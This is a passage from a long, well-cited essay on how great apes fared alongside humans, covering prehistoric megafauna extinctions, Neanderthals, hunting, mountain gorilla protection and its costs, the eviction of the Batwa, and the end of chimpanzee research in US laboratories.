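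A lack of competition also doesn't protect an animal that people want to eat. Gorillas eat mostly leaves and stems, which people mostly don't eat, but mammoths ate grass and people still hunted them. Competition for land became important once farmers cleared forest. Gibbons once lived as far north as the Yellow River in China. *Historical data as a baseline for conservation* found that their decline there steepened sharply from the second half of the nineteenth century, as the human population grew. People did not clear most of the African apes' forest on that scale until recently.

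Of these explanations, the best supported is that human density was low and hunters usually had other game. Neither cause involves goodwill toward apes. The effect of long coexistence with human hunters is harder to judge from apes alone, because the idea is meant to explain why large animals in general survived better in Africa than elsewhere.

### Large mammals on other continents

*Hominins* are humans and the extinct species more closely related to humans than to chimpanzees. They evolved in Africa and had lived in southern Asia for over a million years before *Homo sapiens* spread across the world. Large mammals died out mostly in places where hominins were new. The table follows Svenning and colleagues, except for the 13 percent figure, which comes from *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*.

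| Region | Losses among large animals | When | Hominins before *Homo sapiens*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Moderate, at most 13% in any country | Spread over a long period | Yes |
| Southern Asia | Moderate | 60,000 to 5,000 years ago | Yes |
| Northern Eurasia | More severe | 60,000 to 5,000 years ago | In parts |
| North and South America | Severe, including all ground sloths and relatives of elephants | From 20,000–15,000 to about 5,000 years ago | No |
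| Australia and New Guinea | Nearly total | 60,000 to 40,000 years ago | No |
| Madagascar | Nearly total | About 1,000 years ago | No |

Larger species were more likely to go extinct. Only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating mammals that weighed a tonne or more survived. Great apes are much smaller, which probably helped them. Researchers have also used genomes to reconstruct the past numbers of 139 surviving species of large mammals, and found that over 90 percent had declined steeply, starting between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago.

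Researchers still disagree about how much of this people caused. Those who blame climate point to rapid warming, drying and shrinking habitats during the last ice age. Svenning and colleagues reply that the previous million years had brought several ice ages at least as severe, without comparable losses of large animals. The extinctions also happened at different times in different places, usually around or after the time people arrived. Some species survived every climatic upheaval of the ice age, then died out in the calmer period that followed.

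The same dispute has run for decades over Australia. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* estimates that the large animals disappeared about 13,500 years after people arrived, and finds no link to drought or unstable climate. *Climate-human interaction associated with southeast Australian megafauna extinction patterns* argues that people and climate acted together in the southeast. Archaeologists have found no sites in Australia where people killed these animals, and 13,500 years is far too long for a sudden massacre. But hunters could have wiped the animals out over that time by killing slightly more each year than were born.

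Worldwide, the history of human settlement statistically accounts for 64 percent of the variation in species losses between countries, while climate, in a separate model, accounts for 20 percent. This is good evidence that people mattered most, but weaker evidence of how they mattered, because settlement history in such a model stands in for everything that distinguishes Africa from Australia, including how wary the animals were, how many diseases people carried, and which species had already died out.

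Prey in Africa may have learned or evolved to cope with hominins as hominins slowly became better hunters. Or the most vulnerable African species may have died out much earlier, leaving only the tougher ones by 50,000 years ago. Giant tortoises fit the second explanation, since the largest vanished from Africa first, then from mainland Eurasia, and only much later from Australia, the Americas and many islands.

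Great apes are poor examples of animals adapted to human hunters. A silverback that stands his ground is an easy target for a gun, and Wallace's descriptions suggest that orangutans in his day were less likely to flee from people than wild orangutans are now. Chimpanzees, which scatter and slip away, are a better example. Orangutans also lost most of their range in a region where hominins had lived for over a million years. Long coexistence with hominins predicts well which continents kept their large animals, but it can't be the main reason apes survived.

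### Giant lemurs, a lost gibbon and the largest ape

Madagascar shows what could happen to large, slow-breeding forest primates that had never met a hominin. The island had about 17 species of giant lemur, the largest as heavy as a male gorilla. All of them died out, most within the last two thousand years, and no surviving lemur weighs more than about ten kilograms. Some giant lemur bones have butchery marks. Archaeologists disagree by thousands of years about when people first reached the island, and some researchers blame drought for the extinctions, but the final collapse came as people with cattle spread and burned forest for pasture. Giant lemurs were like orangutans in many ways, but they had no refuge that people could not reach.

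People in China probably drove an ape to extinction within recorded history. It was a gibbon, a small ape closely related to the great apes but not one of them. In 2004, archaeologists in Shaanxi opened a tomb that is about 2,200 to 2,300 years old and probably belonged to the grandmother of China's first emperor. They found part of a gibbon's skull and jaw, which Samuel Turvey and colleagues (2018) identified as a new genus and species, *Junzi imperialis*. Turvey's team compared the skull with 477 skulls of living gibbons and their relatives, and the molars with 789 others, according to Science News' *A 2,200-year-old Chinese tomb held a new gibbon species, now extinct*.

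The evidence that humans caused this gibbon's extinction is circumstantial. The climate was fairly stable, and nobody has definitively traced any vertebrate extinction in the past 10,000 years to natural climate change. Historical records also describe similar gibbons in central and southern China until about 300 years ago, in regions where people were clearing the forest. The anthropologist Terry Harrison doubts that one partial skull, from a captive animal of unknown origin, is enough to establish a new genus. In The Scientist's *Bones in Ancient Tomb Are of Newly Discovered Ape Genus*, the gibbon specialist Thomas Geissmann has no doubt that the species is new. Either way, gibbons have disappeared from nearly all of China, where people admired and painted them for centuries. The cao vit gibbon is down to 74 animals in one patch of limestone forest on the border with Vietnam.

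*Gigantopithecus blacki*, a relative of the orangutan about three metres tall, seems to have died out without human involvement. *The demise of the giant ape Gigantopithecus blacki* (Zhang, Westaway and colleagues, 2024) dates deposits in 22 caves in southern China and puts the extinction between 295,000 and 215,000 years ago. Pollen from the caves shows that the forest was becoming more open and seasonal. Chemical bands in the ape's teeth became less distinct, which the researchers interpret as a sign of a poorer diet and chronic stress. An orangutan species in the same forests switched foods more easily and survived.

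"The demise of the giant ape Gigantopithecus blacki" found no evidence that early hominins contributed to the species' extinction. Svenning and colleagues are less sure, and count it among earlier losses that hominins might have caused. The fossils cannot settle the question because they are only four jaws and many loose teeth, and butchery would rarely leave marks on teeth. But the signs of hunger fit a change in the forest better than hunting, because hunting would have left more food for the survivors.

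### Neanderthals and other hominins

The hominins that died out lived much more like *Homo sapiens* than any ape does. Neanderthals hunted the same animals and sheltered in the same caves. They lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans spread into Europe.

If competition was the cause, a slight disadvantage would have been enough. A population of 10,000 that shrinks by a tenth of a percent each year falls below 100 in about 4,600 years. It loses only ten people in the first year, so no one on either side would have noticed a trend, let alone planned it. *Genomic patterns in the widespread Eurasian lynx* repeats an estimate that modern humans outnumbered the people they replaced about tenfold. That figure comes from counts of sites and stone tools in southwestern France, and other archaeologists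 dispute it.

Neanderthals might also have died out without any rivals. Their groups were small and scattered, and the genome of one woman from Siberia shows that her parents were about as closely related as half-siblings. Inbreeding and a run of bad years can wipe out such a population, though Neanderthals had lived in small groups for a very long time. Sudden cold spells and a huge volcanic eruption in Italy happened around the time they disappeared, but Neanderthals had survived earlier ice ages. There is little direct evidence that modern humans killed them, and no direct evidence of an epidemic.

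Some Neanderthals joined the modern humans who moved into their territory. Most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa get roughly 2 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals. Some Neanderthal groups may therefore have vanished partly because modern humans absorbed them, which could not have happened to gorillas.

Competition with modern humans probably contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance, since several other hominins disappeared during the same expansion. In debates about AI, people cite the Neanderthals to show that a weaker population can vanish even if the stronger side suffers losses in fighting and has nobody in charge. The case shows that this can happen, but not that it usually does. It is also weak evidence about the role of intelligence, because archaeologists disagree about whether Neanderthals were less intelligent.

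### Hunting for profit and trying to exterminate

By the nineteenth century, hunters had rifles, railways and steamships. In North America, hide hunters and others reduced the bison from tens of millions to about a thousand by 1889. Some army officers welcomed the slaughter because it deprived the peoples of the Great Plains of food. A few ranchers and officials then protected the remaining herds, and bison survived. Passenger pigeons numbered in the billions, and hunters used the telegraph to find their nesting colonies and trains to carry the meat to market. The last one died at the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914. The hunters did not want to wipe out the pigeons, and would have made more money if the birds had survived.

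Whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century. They reduced the number of blue whales around Antarctica from more than 200,000 to a few hundred, but no species of great whale died out. Companies quit whaling as whales became too rare for hunting to cover the cost of the ships, and governments eventually banned commercial whaling.

Without that rising cost, profit would not have saved the whales. A population of 100 whales that grows by 3 percent a year yields three whales a year indefinitely. A company that kills all 100 at once and invests the proceeds at 6 percent earns the value of six whales a year. Great ape populations grow no faster than 3 percent a year, so hunters' interest in future meat would have protected them poorly too.

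Deliberate extermination has a mixed record. Vaccination ended the natural spread of the smallpox virus in 1977, after it had killed some 300 million people in the 20th century, but laboratories in the United States and Russia still keep samples for research. The screwworm is a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living cattle. Governments drove it out of North and Central America as far south as Panama by releasing vast numbers of sterile males, which mated with females without producing young. The fly survived in South America, and since 2023 it has spread back north into Mexico.

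A reader's comment at The Argument, an online magazine, cites the mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* as a counterexample to the idea that more intelligent species control the fate of others. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, mostly in Africa, where this mosquito is one of its main carriers. People have strong reason to eradicate it but have not managed to, although a campaign around 1940 removed a close relative from Brazil, where it had recently arrived. Mosquitoes breed within weeks in any puddle, whereas a female gorilla raises only a few young in her lifetime, so an effort that mosquitoes would easily survive would have wiped out the apes.

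Great apes survived because nobody stood to gain from killing all of them, and until recently no trade in them was large enough to wipe them out by accident, as commercial hunting did to the passenger pigeon. Apes were far easier to exterminate than mosquitoes, which people have failed to eliminate even though most would gladly be rid of them.

### Counting the survivors

Chimpanzees and bonobos are humans' closest living relatives only because every closer relative has died out. About 100,000 years ago there were at least four other kinds of hominin: Neanderthals in the west, Denisovans in Asia, and two small species on the islands of Flores and Luzon. *Homo erectus* may also have survived on Java, where its latest fossils are slightly more than 100,000 years old. There were also more kinds of great ape. Svenning and colleagues list several orangutans among the extinct animals of mainland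 southern Asia. The table counts only one of these orangutans and accepts *Junzi* as a species.

| Group | About 100,000 years ago | Today |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | 1 | 1 |
| Other hominins | 4 or 5 | 0 |
| Great apes | At least 8 | 7 |
| Gibbons | At least 21 | 20 |

Apes are the only weaker relatives of humans alive today, so looking only at living species creates a selection effect that leaves out extinct relatives such as the Neanderthals. Seven in eight great ape species have survived, but the share falls to a little over half when the count includes the other hominins, none of which survived. These figures refute the claim that humans' weaker relatives have generally survived. They also fit the idea that species fared worse the more their needs overlapped with those of humans.

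The table is not enough to estimate the odds that a weaker species will survive a stronger one. It does not show why any species disappeared, and climate or interbreeding may explain some of the losses. The cases are also not independent, because a single expansion of *Homo sapiens* may have affected all of the other hominins. The numbers also depend on how researchers define a species. Zoologists recognised the Tapanuli orangutan only in 2017, and some researchers would count Neanderthals as *Homo sapiens*. If hunters killed the last mainland orangutans, humans have already exterminated at least one kind of great ape, though they were far less powerful then than they are now.

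The African part of the count is the least reliable. Bones decay quickly in the acidic soil of rainforests, and palaeontologists have found almost no fossils of chimpanzees or gorillas. Another African ape could have died out in the last 100,000 years without our knowing, which would make the true survival rate lower than seven in eight.

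## What has deliberate protection achieved, and what has it cost?

Mountain gorillas are the best example of what protection can do for great apes. They live in two forests, one on the Virunga volcanoes, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo meet, and the other at Bwindi, mostly in Uganda. Their population has grown from fewer than 620 in the 1980s to more than 1,000 now, according to Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026). The environmental news site Mongabay reported that they were the only great apes increasing in number when the IUCN moved them from Critically Endangered to Endangered in 2018.

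The Virunga population has the longer record. Robbins, Gray and colleagues (2011), in *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas*, give counts of 275 gorillas in the early 1970s, 254 in 1981, 320 in 1989 and 380 in 2003. By 2016 there were about 650, according to *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns in the Virunga Massif*.

### From park boundaries to daily guards

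Parks were the first protective measure, but they protected gorillas only where governments kept to the boundaries. In the late 1960s Rwanda's government gave about 40 percent of its gorilla park to farmers growing pyrethrum, a daisy used in insecticide. The three Virunga parks now cover 450 square kilometres, surrounded by farmland with up to 820 people per square kilometre. Without the parks, most of the forest inside them would probably have been cleared for farming.

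Patrols in the Virungas guard against poachers, who rarely want gorilla meat. But the snares that poachers set for antelope also catch gorillas, and poachers have killed adult gorillas to take infants for sale. By the time of the 2011 study, the parks and conservation charities had at least 225 field staff, more than one for every two gorillas. That was more than 50 per 100 square kilometres, over 20 times the world average. These staff removed over 1,500 snares a year.

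From the late 1960s researchers, and later park staff, also *habituated* gorillas, visiting a group calmly until the animals behaved normally with people nearby. Each habituated group now has its own team of trackers, who stay with it throughout the day, deter poachers, and notice when a gorilla is limping or coughing. Vets can then dart the animal and cut off a snare, or treat an infection, but they usually step in only when it might otherwise die.

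Habituation also makes tourism possible. Nearly 20,000 people visited Rwanda's habituated groups in 2008 and brought in about $8 million for the park service. Because visitors could infect the gorillas, they were supposed to stay at least seven metres away, but dense vegetation and curious gorillas made this difficult.

These measures held up surprisingly well during the war in Rwanda. Only one mountain gorilla died because of the fighting between 1990 and 1994, according to Mitani, Abwe and colleagues (2024), in *Future coexistence with great apes will require major changes to policy*. But in Congo, people massacred at least ten gorillas in 2007, and rebels then occupied the gorillas' part of Virunga National Park for over a year, according to the primatologist Liz Williamson in Gorilla Journal's *Gorillas on the IUCN Red List of Threatened Species*. The rangers had to leave, which left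 the gorillas unprotected.

### Did the extra care make the difference?

About 30 percent of Virunga gorillas were not habituated at the time of the 2011 study. They had the parks and patrols, which Robbins and colleagues call conventional conservation, but not the daily guards and vets, which they call extreme conservation. The researchers could therefore compare the two approaches in the same forest over the same years, from 1967 to 2008.

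The number of habituated gorillas rose from 30 to 339, but 122 of these had joined because people habituated more groups. Others had moved in or out by themselves. The researchers therefore used an equation that separates growth from transfers:

number this month = number last month × (1 + monthly growth rate) + arrivals − departures

They calculated the yearly growth rate that would produce the actual final number of gorillas, then repeated the calculation with some of the deaths removed or added.

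| Virunga gorillas, 1967–2008 | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Habituated groups | +4.1% |
| Habituated groups, if people had killed none of them | +4.6% |
| Habituated groups, if every gorilla that vets treated had died | +2.2% |
| Unhabituated groups | −0.7% |

A population growing 4.1 percent a year doubles in about 17 years, while one shrinking 0.7 percent a year halves in about a century. The gap between the groups' growth rates is 4.8 percentage points. Vets treated habituated gorillas 112 times, for snare wounds, respiratory disease and other conditions. Treatment could explain at most 1.9 points, or 40 percent of the gap, assuming every patient would otherwise have died. In a second model, which gives lower growth rates overall, treatment added only 0.8 points if half the patients would have recovered without it.

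Robbins and colleagues attribute the other 60 percent or more mainly to protection from poachers, but they reached this figure by elimination. Staff did not choose at random which groups to habituate, and they may have picked groups that were more settled or easier to reach. The researchers found no significant effect of food supply or group size on how well females reproduced, but they could test this only in habituated groups because nobody had records of births and deaths in the others. "Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns in the Virunga Massif" suggests that differences in vegetation may also explain why gorilla numbers grew faster in some parts of the volcanoes. The guards may also have driven poachers toward unguarded groups, which would make them look more useful to the whole population than they were.

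Still, 4.8 points is a very large gap for an animal that breeds so slowly, and it appeared in all five intervals between censuses. Chance variation in births and deaths would explain only a small part of the gap. The daily guards and vets probably turned a stable or slightly shrinking population into a growing one. The study can't show how gorillas would have fared without any protection, because even the unhabituated groups lived in one of the most heavily patrolled forests in the world.

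### Grauer's gorilla

Grauer's gorilla, which lives nearby in eastern Congo, had much weaker protection and has declined by about 60 percent since the 1990s. The two subspecies differ in other ways too, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of protection. People in the Virungas don't traditionally eat gorillas, whereas hunters killed thousands of Grauer's gorillas to feed illegal miners. The war was also at its worst in the forests where most Grauer's gorillas lived. These gorillas are spread over some 19,700 square kilometres, more than 40 times the area of the Virunga parks. Guarding that area at the Virungas' staffing level would take nearly 10,000 people.

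Comparing places within the range of Grauer's gorilla avoids some of these problems. Local communities manage the Oku Community Reserve and the Nkuba Conservation Area, where gorilla numbers stayed fairly stable for two decades. Solarz (2026), in *A New IUCN Green Status Assessment on the Eastern Gorilla*, quotes a conservation director at the Jane Goodall Institute who sees a realistic chance of improving the subspecies' conservation by giving communities more protected areas to manage. But Oku and Nkuba may have had fewer soldiers and miners to begin with.

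Saving a very small population takes even more work per animal. On Mount Tshiaberimu in Congo, a population model predicted that a few isolated Grauer's gorillas would probably die out within 50 years unless somebody added females. In 2024, after more than ten years of planning, conservationists released four females that they had rescued from traffickers as infants and raised in a sanctuary. All four joined a wild silverback's group, and one gave birth in May 2026, according to Re:wild's *Critically endangered gorilla orphaned as a baby gives birth* (2026).

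### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

In August 2026 the IUCN published its first Green Status assessment of the eastern gorilla, the species to which both subspecies belong. The Green Status measures how close a species is to full recovery, whereas the Red List measures how likely it is to go extinct. A fully recovered species has viable populations throughout its historical range that play their normal part in the ecosystem. Scores range from zero, when no wild animals are left, to 100 percent, for full recovery.

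The assessors reconstructed where eastern gorillas lived around the turn of the nineteenth century and divided that range into five areas, four for Grauer's gorilla and one for the mountain gorilla. In workshops, experts judged the gorillas' condition and the threats to them in each area. They then estimated how the gorillas would be doing today if nobody had protected them, how they will probably do if protection continues, and what would happen if it shrank or stopped. The IUCN defines *conservation legacy* as the difference between today's score and the estimated score without past protection.

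Grauer's gorilla scored 15 percent, which the IUCN classes as Critically Depleted, and the mountain gorilla scored 25 percent, or Largely Depleted. The mountain gorilla's score is low for a famous success because a population can double and still be small, and because farms surround both of its forests, leaving it little room to spread. Jessica Junker, who led the assessment, said conservation had "made the difference between survival and extinction in some regions". The assessors concluded that Grauer's gorilla would be significantly worse off without past conservation and would probably decline rapidly if protection weakened. They also warned that mountain gorillas could quickly lose their recent gains.

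Nobody can observe a world without gorilla conservation, so the estimate of its effect depends on expert judgement. More than 60 experts contributed to or reviewed the work, most of them from the countries where the gorillas live. Many also work in conservation and may be inclined to think it succeeds. But the conclusion fits the Virunga study, in which even heavy patrols were barely enough to keep the unhabituated groups from shrinking.

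### Guards and local extinction

*Lack of conservation effort rapidly increases African great ape extinction risk* (Tranquilli, Abedi-Lartey and colleagues, 2012) is a broader test, using records from 109 parks, reserves and managed forests in 16 countries across tropical Africa. All of these areas had apes when the records began. Between 1990 and 2009, apes disappeared or nearly disappeared from 14 of them, all in Ghana, Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire.

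For each area, the team calculated the share of years in which it had guards, a conservation charity, tourism or a research station. Apes were more likely to survive where any of these had been present for longer. Guards and charities predicted survival about equally well, and better than tourism or research did. Apes fared worse in richer countries and where more people lived nearby, but neither factor mattered as much as conservation effort.

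Fourteen losses are too few to estimate so many effects well, and areas with guards tended to have the other three as well. Some of the causation could also run the other way, since tourists and ape researchers have little reason to stay once the apes are gone. This is less of a problem for guards, who often protect timber and other wildlife too. The study also recorded only whether guards were present, so a poorly paid guard without boots counted the same as a well-equipped patrol.

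A follow-up, *Protected Areas in Tropical Africa*, found that threats to protected areas were lower where guards had long been present, but not where there were more guards. The researchers suggest that guards' pay, training and motivation may matter more than their number. If they are right, other parks might be able to keep their apes with fewer staff than the Virungas have.

Most measures have much weaker evidence, or none. In *A Severe Lack of Evidence Limits Effective Conservation of the World's Primates*, Junker, Petrovan and colleagues (2020) reviewed about 13,000 primate studies published between 1971 and 2015 and found only 80 that tested whether a conservation measure worked. Experts had listed 162 possible measures, such as patrols, education and moving animals, and researchers had tested 66 of them. For 52 of those 66, a panel could not tell from the evidence whether the measure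 helped.

The panel rated no measure as ineffective or harmful, but this probably reflects what gets published more than how well the measures work. Failures are hard to publish, and managers with a population in trouble usually try several measures at once, which makes it hard to tell whether any one of them failed. In interviews about western chimpanzees, experts said donors preferred projects that combine conservation with local development to projects that strengthen law enforcement, even though evidence that the combined projects work is lacking.

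### What people spend

Conservation spending is most completely documented for orangutans. Santika, Sherman and colleagues calculated in *Effectiveness of 20 years of conservation investments in protecting orangutans* (2022) that governments, charities, companies and communities spent about $1 billion on them between 2000 and 2019. They modelled spending against changes in orangutan numbers and found that protecting habitat, patrolling and public outreach gave the best return. The money may have slowed the decline but did not stop it, since Erik Meijaard, one of the researchers, told Mongabay for *How many orangutans does $1 billion save?* (2022) that the world had still lost 100,000 orangutans over the period.

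Ledgard and Meijaard (2021), in *Digital wallets for endangered wild animals*, put conservation spending at $1.30 a day for each wild orangutan, or about $475 a year. At that rate, spending on all of the roughly 900,000 wild great apes would total about $430 million a year. Actual spending is probably lower. Two of the main donors, the Arcus Foundation and the United States Fish and Wildlife Service, together gave about $18 million for ape conservation and research in 2019.

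Protecting mountain gorillas costs far more per animal. If wages and equipment for each of the 225 field staff in the Virungas cost $5,000 a year, which is only a guess, these staff alone would cost about $2,800 per gorilla each year. Vets, offices and vehicles would add to that. Tourists' permit fees can cover much of the cost. Rwanda has charged foreign visitors $1,500 for a permit since 2017, and Uganda charges $800. At Rwanda's price, 20,000 visitors a year, the number in 2008, would bring in $30 million annually. But most apes live in places that few tourists will visit, and Mitani and colleagues write that philanthropic foundations provide most of the money for ape conservation, with no long-term plan to sustain it.

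Estimates of the cost of halting the decline are few and poor. In 2003, UN News' *$25 million needed to save great apes from extinction, UN agencies say* gave that figure for all the great apes together. It was much too low, because orangutans alone have since received about twice that every year and have kept declining. At the other extreme, staffing the western lowland gorillas' range of roughly 700,000 square kilometres at the Virungas' level would take 350,000 people and cost about $1.75 billion a year at the same guessed wage.

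| Sum | Dollars a year | Share of world income |
|---|---|---|
| Ape grants from two large donors, 2019 | 18 million | 1 part in 6 million |
| Orangutan conservation, 2000–2019 average | 50 million | 1 part in 2 million |
| All great apes at the orangutan rate | 430 million | 1 part in 260,000 |
| Virunga staffing for western lowland gorillas | 1.75 billion | 1 part in 63,000 |

The shares are based on a world income of $110 trillion a year. Scientific American reported an older estimate of $76 billion a year for protecting 17 percent of the world's land for all species, and even that is less than 0.1 percent of world income.

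By this measure, humanity as a whole cares about great apes, but only slightly. But the table leaves out the largest cost, what people give up by leaving forest standing. A government that refuses a mining or palm oil concession loses tax revenue and jobs, and that loss doesn't appear in conservation budgets. The people who give up the most are also much poorer than the average donor.

### Rangers and the Batwa

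About 200 rangers have died on duty in Virunga National Park. Gunmen killed twelve of them in a single ambush in April 2020. Many rangers died because the park lies in a war zone where militias make money from charcoal, fish and minerals. Mountain gorillas occupy only a small part of the park's 7,800 square kilometres, so not all of these deaths resulted from protecting them.

Governments also harmed some of the region's poorest people by creating gorilla parks. The Batwa had lived by hunting and gathering in the forests that became the parks. In 1991, Uganda's government turned Bwindi and Mgahinga into national parks and expelled the Batwa. Most received no land, and many became labourers or squatters on other people's farms. Thirty years later, Uganda's Constitutional Court ruled that the state owed them redress.

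In the 1970s, Congolese authorities forced Batwa out of Kahuzi-Biega, the best-known park for Grauer's gorillas. Some families moved back in 2018, and human rights investigators accused park guards and soldiers of killing Batwa while driving them out again. In a decision made public in 2024, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights found that Congo had violated the Batwa's rights.

It is doubtful that the evictions were necessary. Keeping farmers from clearing the forest was probably essential in such a crowded region, but the Batwa were few and did not clear it for crops. Removing them also did not save the gorillas of Kahuzi-Biega, which soldiers, miners and hunters killed in large numbers two decades later. Mitani and colleagues argue that law enforcement alone is unlikely to protect wildlife, particularly where the law keeps people off land they have long had customary rights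 to. Bwindi's gorillas did increase after the evictions, but patrols, veterinary care and tourism began in the same period, and nobody has separated the effects of each.

### The aid cuts since 2025

In January 2025 the United States froze most of its foreign aid, and by July it had closed USAID, its development agency. USAID had been spending more than $300 million a year on biodiversity worldwide, including long-running programmes in the forests of the Congo basin. The government also halted many grants for conservation abroad from the Fish and Wildlife Service, which runs the Great Ape Conservation Fund and was one of the two donors who gave the $18 million in 2019.

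No one yet knows how many apes have been lost because of the cuts. Surveys of the same forest are often five or ten years apart, and changes in a slow-breeding population take time to appear. In eastern Congo, the effect of the cuts will be especially hard to isolate because the rebel group M23 captured the cities of Goma and Bukavu in early 2025, within weeks of the freeze. Kahuzi-Biega lies just outside Bukavu.

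Rwanda's mountain gorillas are probably the least vulnerable to cuts in outside funding, because visitors pay for much of their protection. Parks in Congo depend more on outside money because war keeps tourists away. Robbins and colleagues noted that charities' funding of field staff was especially important during military conflict. If the guards left, habituated gorillas would be in more danger than unhabituated ones, because they no longer run from people.

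Protecting the mountain gorillas depends on cooperation between countries as well as money, and that cooperation can also lapse. *International cooperation and conflict* (2026) recommends that the countries sharing the gorillas reaffirm or renegotiate their agreements, and it recommends re-forming the broad coalition behind the gorillas' protection. Two of those countries, Rwanda and Congo, have been on opposite sides of the war, and gorillas cross the border between them.

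## Do people spare apes out of sympathy, usefulness or law?

Tourists pay to see mountain gorillas because they like them, so sympathy and income both favour keeping the gorillas alive. In laboratories, sympathy and usefulness conflicted. Medical researchers valued chimpanzees as stand-ins for human patients, so they bred them, infected them and caged them. How people treated these chimpanzees once they had little use for them is therefore good evidence about sympathy.

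### Chimpanzees in American laboratories

American laboratories at first took chimpanzees from the wild, where hunters usually shot a mother to get her infant. The US Air Force bought dozens of young chimpanzees from Africa in the 1950s, and NASA launched one of them, Ham, into space in 1961. Imports largely stopped when trade restrictions took effect in the mid-1970s, and laboratories relied on breeding instead. In 1986 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, began breeding chimpanzees for AIDS research. The programme disappointed researchers because HIV infects chimpanzees but almost never makes them ill. By 1995 there were more chimpanzees than researchers wanted, and NIH stopped breeding the ones it owned or supported.

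The US decision to spare surplus laboratory chimpanzees is one of the clearest cases of restraint toward any ape. Laboratories routinely kill surplus mice, and killing the chimpanzees would have saved money, but a National Research Council panel advised against it in 1997. In 2000 Congress passed a law that created a sanctuary system for retired chimpanzees and let staff kill one only for its own good. Since a captive chimpanzee can live past 40, taxpayers took on decades of upkeep and got almost nothing in return.

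NIH still kept hundreds of chimpanzees available for experiments. In 2010 it announced that it would move its colony from Alamogordo, New Mexico, where nobody did invasive research, to a Texas centre where researchers could use the animals again. The move would have saved $2 million a year. Activists, primatologists and the state's governor objected, three senators asked for a study, and NIH suspended the plan. The Institute of Medicine published the study, *Chimpanzees in Biomedical and Behavioral Research*, in 2011.

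At that time 937 chimpanzees were available for research in the United States, and the government supported 612 of them. Researchers used few of them. Only 53 of NIH's more than 94,000 active projects involved chimpanzees, and hepatitis accounted for the largest share of such projects over the previous decade. The committee proposed that NIH fund a biomedical experiment on chimpanzees only if it met all of these conditions:

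- no other suitable model exists, such as another animal or cells in a dish;
- researchers could not ethically do the experiment on people;
- without chimpanzees, important progress against a life-threatening or debilitating disease would stop or slow significantly.

By this standard, the committee found most current biomedical use of chimpanzees unnecessary. It made a possible exception for some antibody drugs already in development and split evenly on whether developing a hepatitis C vaccine required chimpanzees.

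NIH accepted the report. In 2013 it decided to retire more than 300 chimpanzees and keep 50 in reserve for cases such as a public health emergency, according to Mongabay's *U.S. National Institutes of Health to stop using chimpanzees for research altogether* (2015). In June 2015 the US Fish and Wildlife Service listed captive chimpanzees as endangered, as wild ones already were, so researchers needed a permit for any experiment that might harm a chimpanzee. That November NIH gave up the reserve too.

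### Conscience or substitutes?

Officials mostly gave practical reasons for the change. In the NIH's statement (2015), director Francis Collins cited "significantly reduced demand" for chimpanzees and said he knew of nobody who had applied for one of the new permits. Fee reports in *Medical testing on chimpanzees no longer allowed* that Collins considered such tests no longer necessary. The Institute of Medicine's committee based its conclusions largely on progress in alternatives, including genetically modified mice, cell cultures, computer models and trials in people.

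But the alternatives don't explain why chimpanzee experiments had to be indispensable. Researchers don't have to show that medical progress would stall without their mouse experiments. NIH had not asked the committee about ethics, yet the committee decided that chimpanzees' closeness to humans demanded "greater justification" for experimenting on them. The standard was raised for moral reasons, and very little research still met it because substitutes had improved. The new rules also caused part of the fall in demand, since a scientist who expects a refusal will probably not apply.

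Hepatitis C is the best test of how much people were willing to give up. The virus kills roughly a quarter of a million people a year, and chimpanzees were the only other animals that researchers could reliably infect with it. Half the committee thought chimpanzees might be needed to develop a vaccine, but NIH closed the programme anyway. More than a decade later there was still no vaccine, though nobody knows whether research on chimpanzees would have led to one. Drugs that cure most infections had reached patients shortly before the programme ended, so NIH probably gave up something, but much less than it would have in 1990.

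Other governments also acted once a ban would cost them little. The table uses the Institute of Medicine's account of European policy.

| Place | Year of decision | Research on great apes at the time | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1997 | None since at least 1986 | None |
| Netherlands | 2003 | Hepatitis C vaccine work under way | Vaccine experiments begun before 2003 |
| European Union | 2010 | None for at least six years | Conserving the species, or a grave human disease with no alternative |
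| United States (NIH funding) | 2015 | No new biomedical projects since 2013 | None for biomedical research |

The British government said that experiments on great apes were unethical because of the apes' minds and behaviour. It may well have meant this, but no British scientist had to stop an experiment. The European Union's exception for grave diseases is more revealing because it specifies in advance when apes would lose their protection. If an epidemic threatened people and only apes could help researchers stop it, a member state could ask the European Commission for permission to use them.

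The continued use of monkeys is further evidence that substitutes mattered. Collins said in his statement that NIH would continue research with other primates, and some of the alternatives to chimpanzees were monkeys. Flynn (2026), in *Cambodia was told to clean up its monkey trade*, reports that dealers in Cambodia still capture, breed and export long-tailed macaques for laboratories. The trade surged during the development of COVID-19 vaccines, and wild numbers in the country have plummeted. Long-tailed macaques are endangered too, so rarity alone doesn't explain why laboratories stopped using chimpanzees but not macaques. Macaques are more useful to researchers, and people may also care about them less.

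Ending the research did not secure a future for the laboratory population. NIH later reported that it had moved 203 chimpanzees to the federal sanctuary, where they live far better than in a laboratory but don't breed. Under the 1995 ban, planners had expected the federally funded population to largely disappear by about 2037. People kept the population going while they had a use for it, even though they treated many of the chimpanzees badly, and let it die out once sympathy prevailed and they began treating the animals well.

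### How much do people care?

In *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time* (2019), Aurélien Miralles, Michel Raymond and Guillaume Lecointre measured how people's sympathy varies across species. They showed pairs of photographs to about 3,500 people, drawing each pair at random from a set of around fifty organisms that ranged from mammals to plants. They measured empathy by asking which organism's feelings the viewer could understand better, and compassion by asking which one the viewer would save first if both were in danger of dying.

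In an online survey, participants' empathy for a species fell steeply with the time since its ancestors separated from those of humans, then levelled off at a minimum for very distant organisms. Compassion followed a similar pattern. The researchers suspect that people respond to human-like features, such as a face or a hand, which closer relatives are more likely to have. The participants gave up nothing by making their choices, and people who volunteer for a survey about animals may be unusually fond of them. Still, great apes clearly attract more empathy and compassion than more distant relatives of humans.

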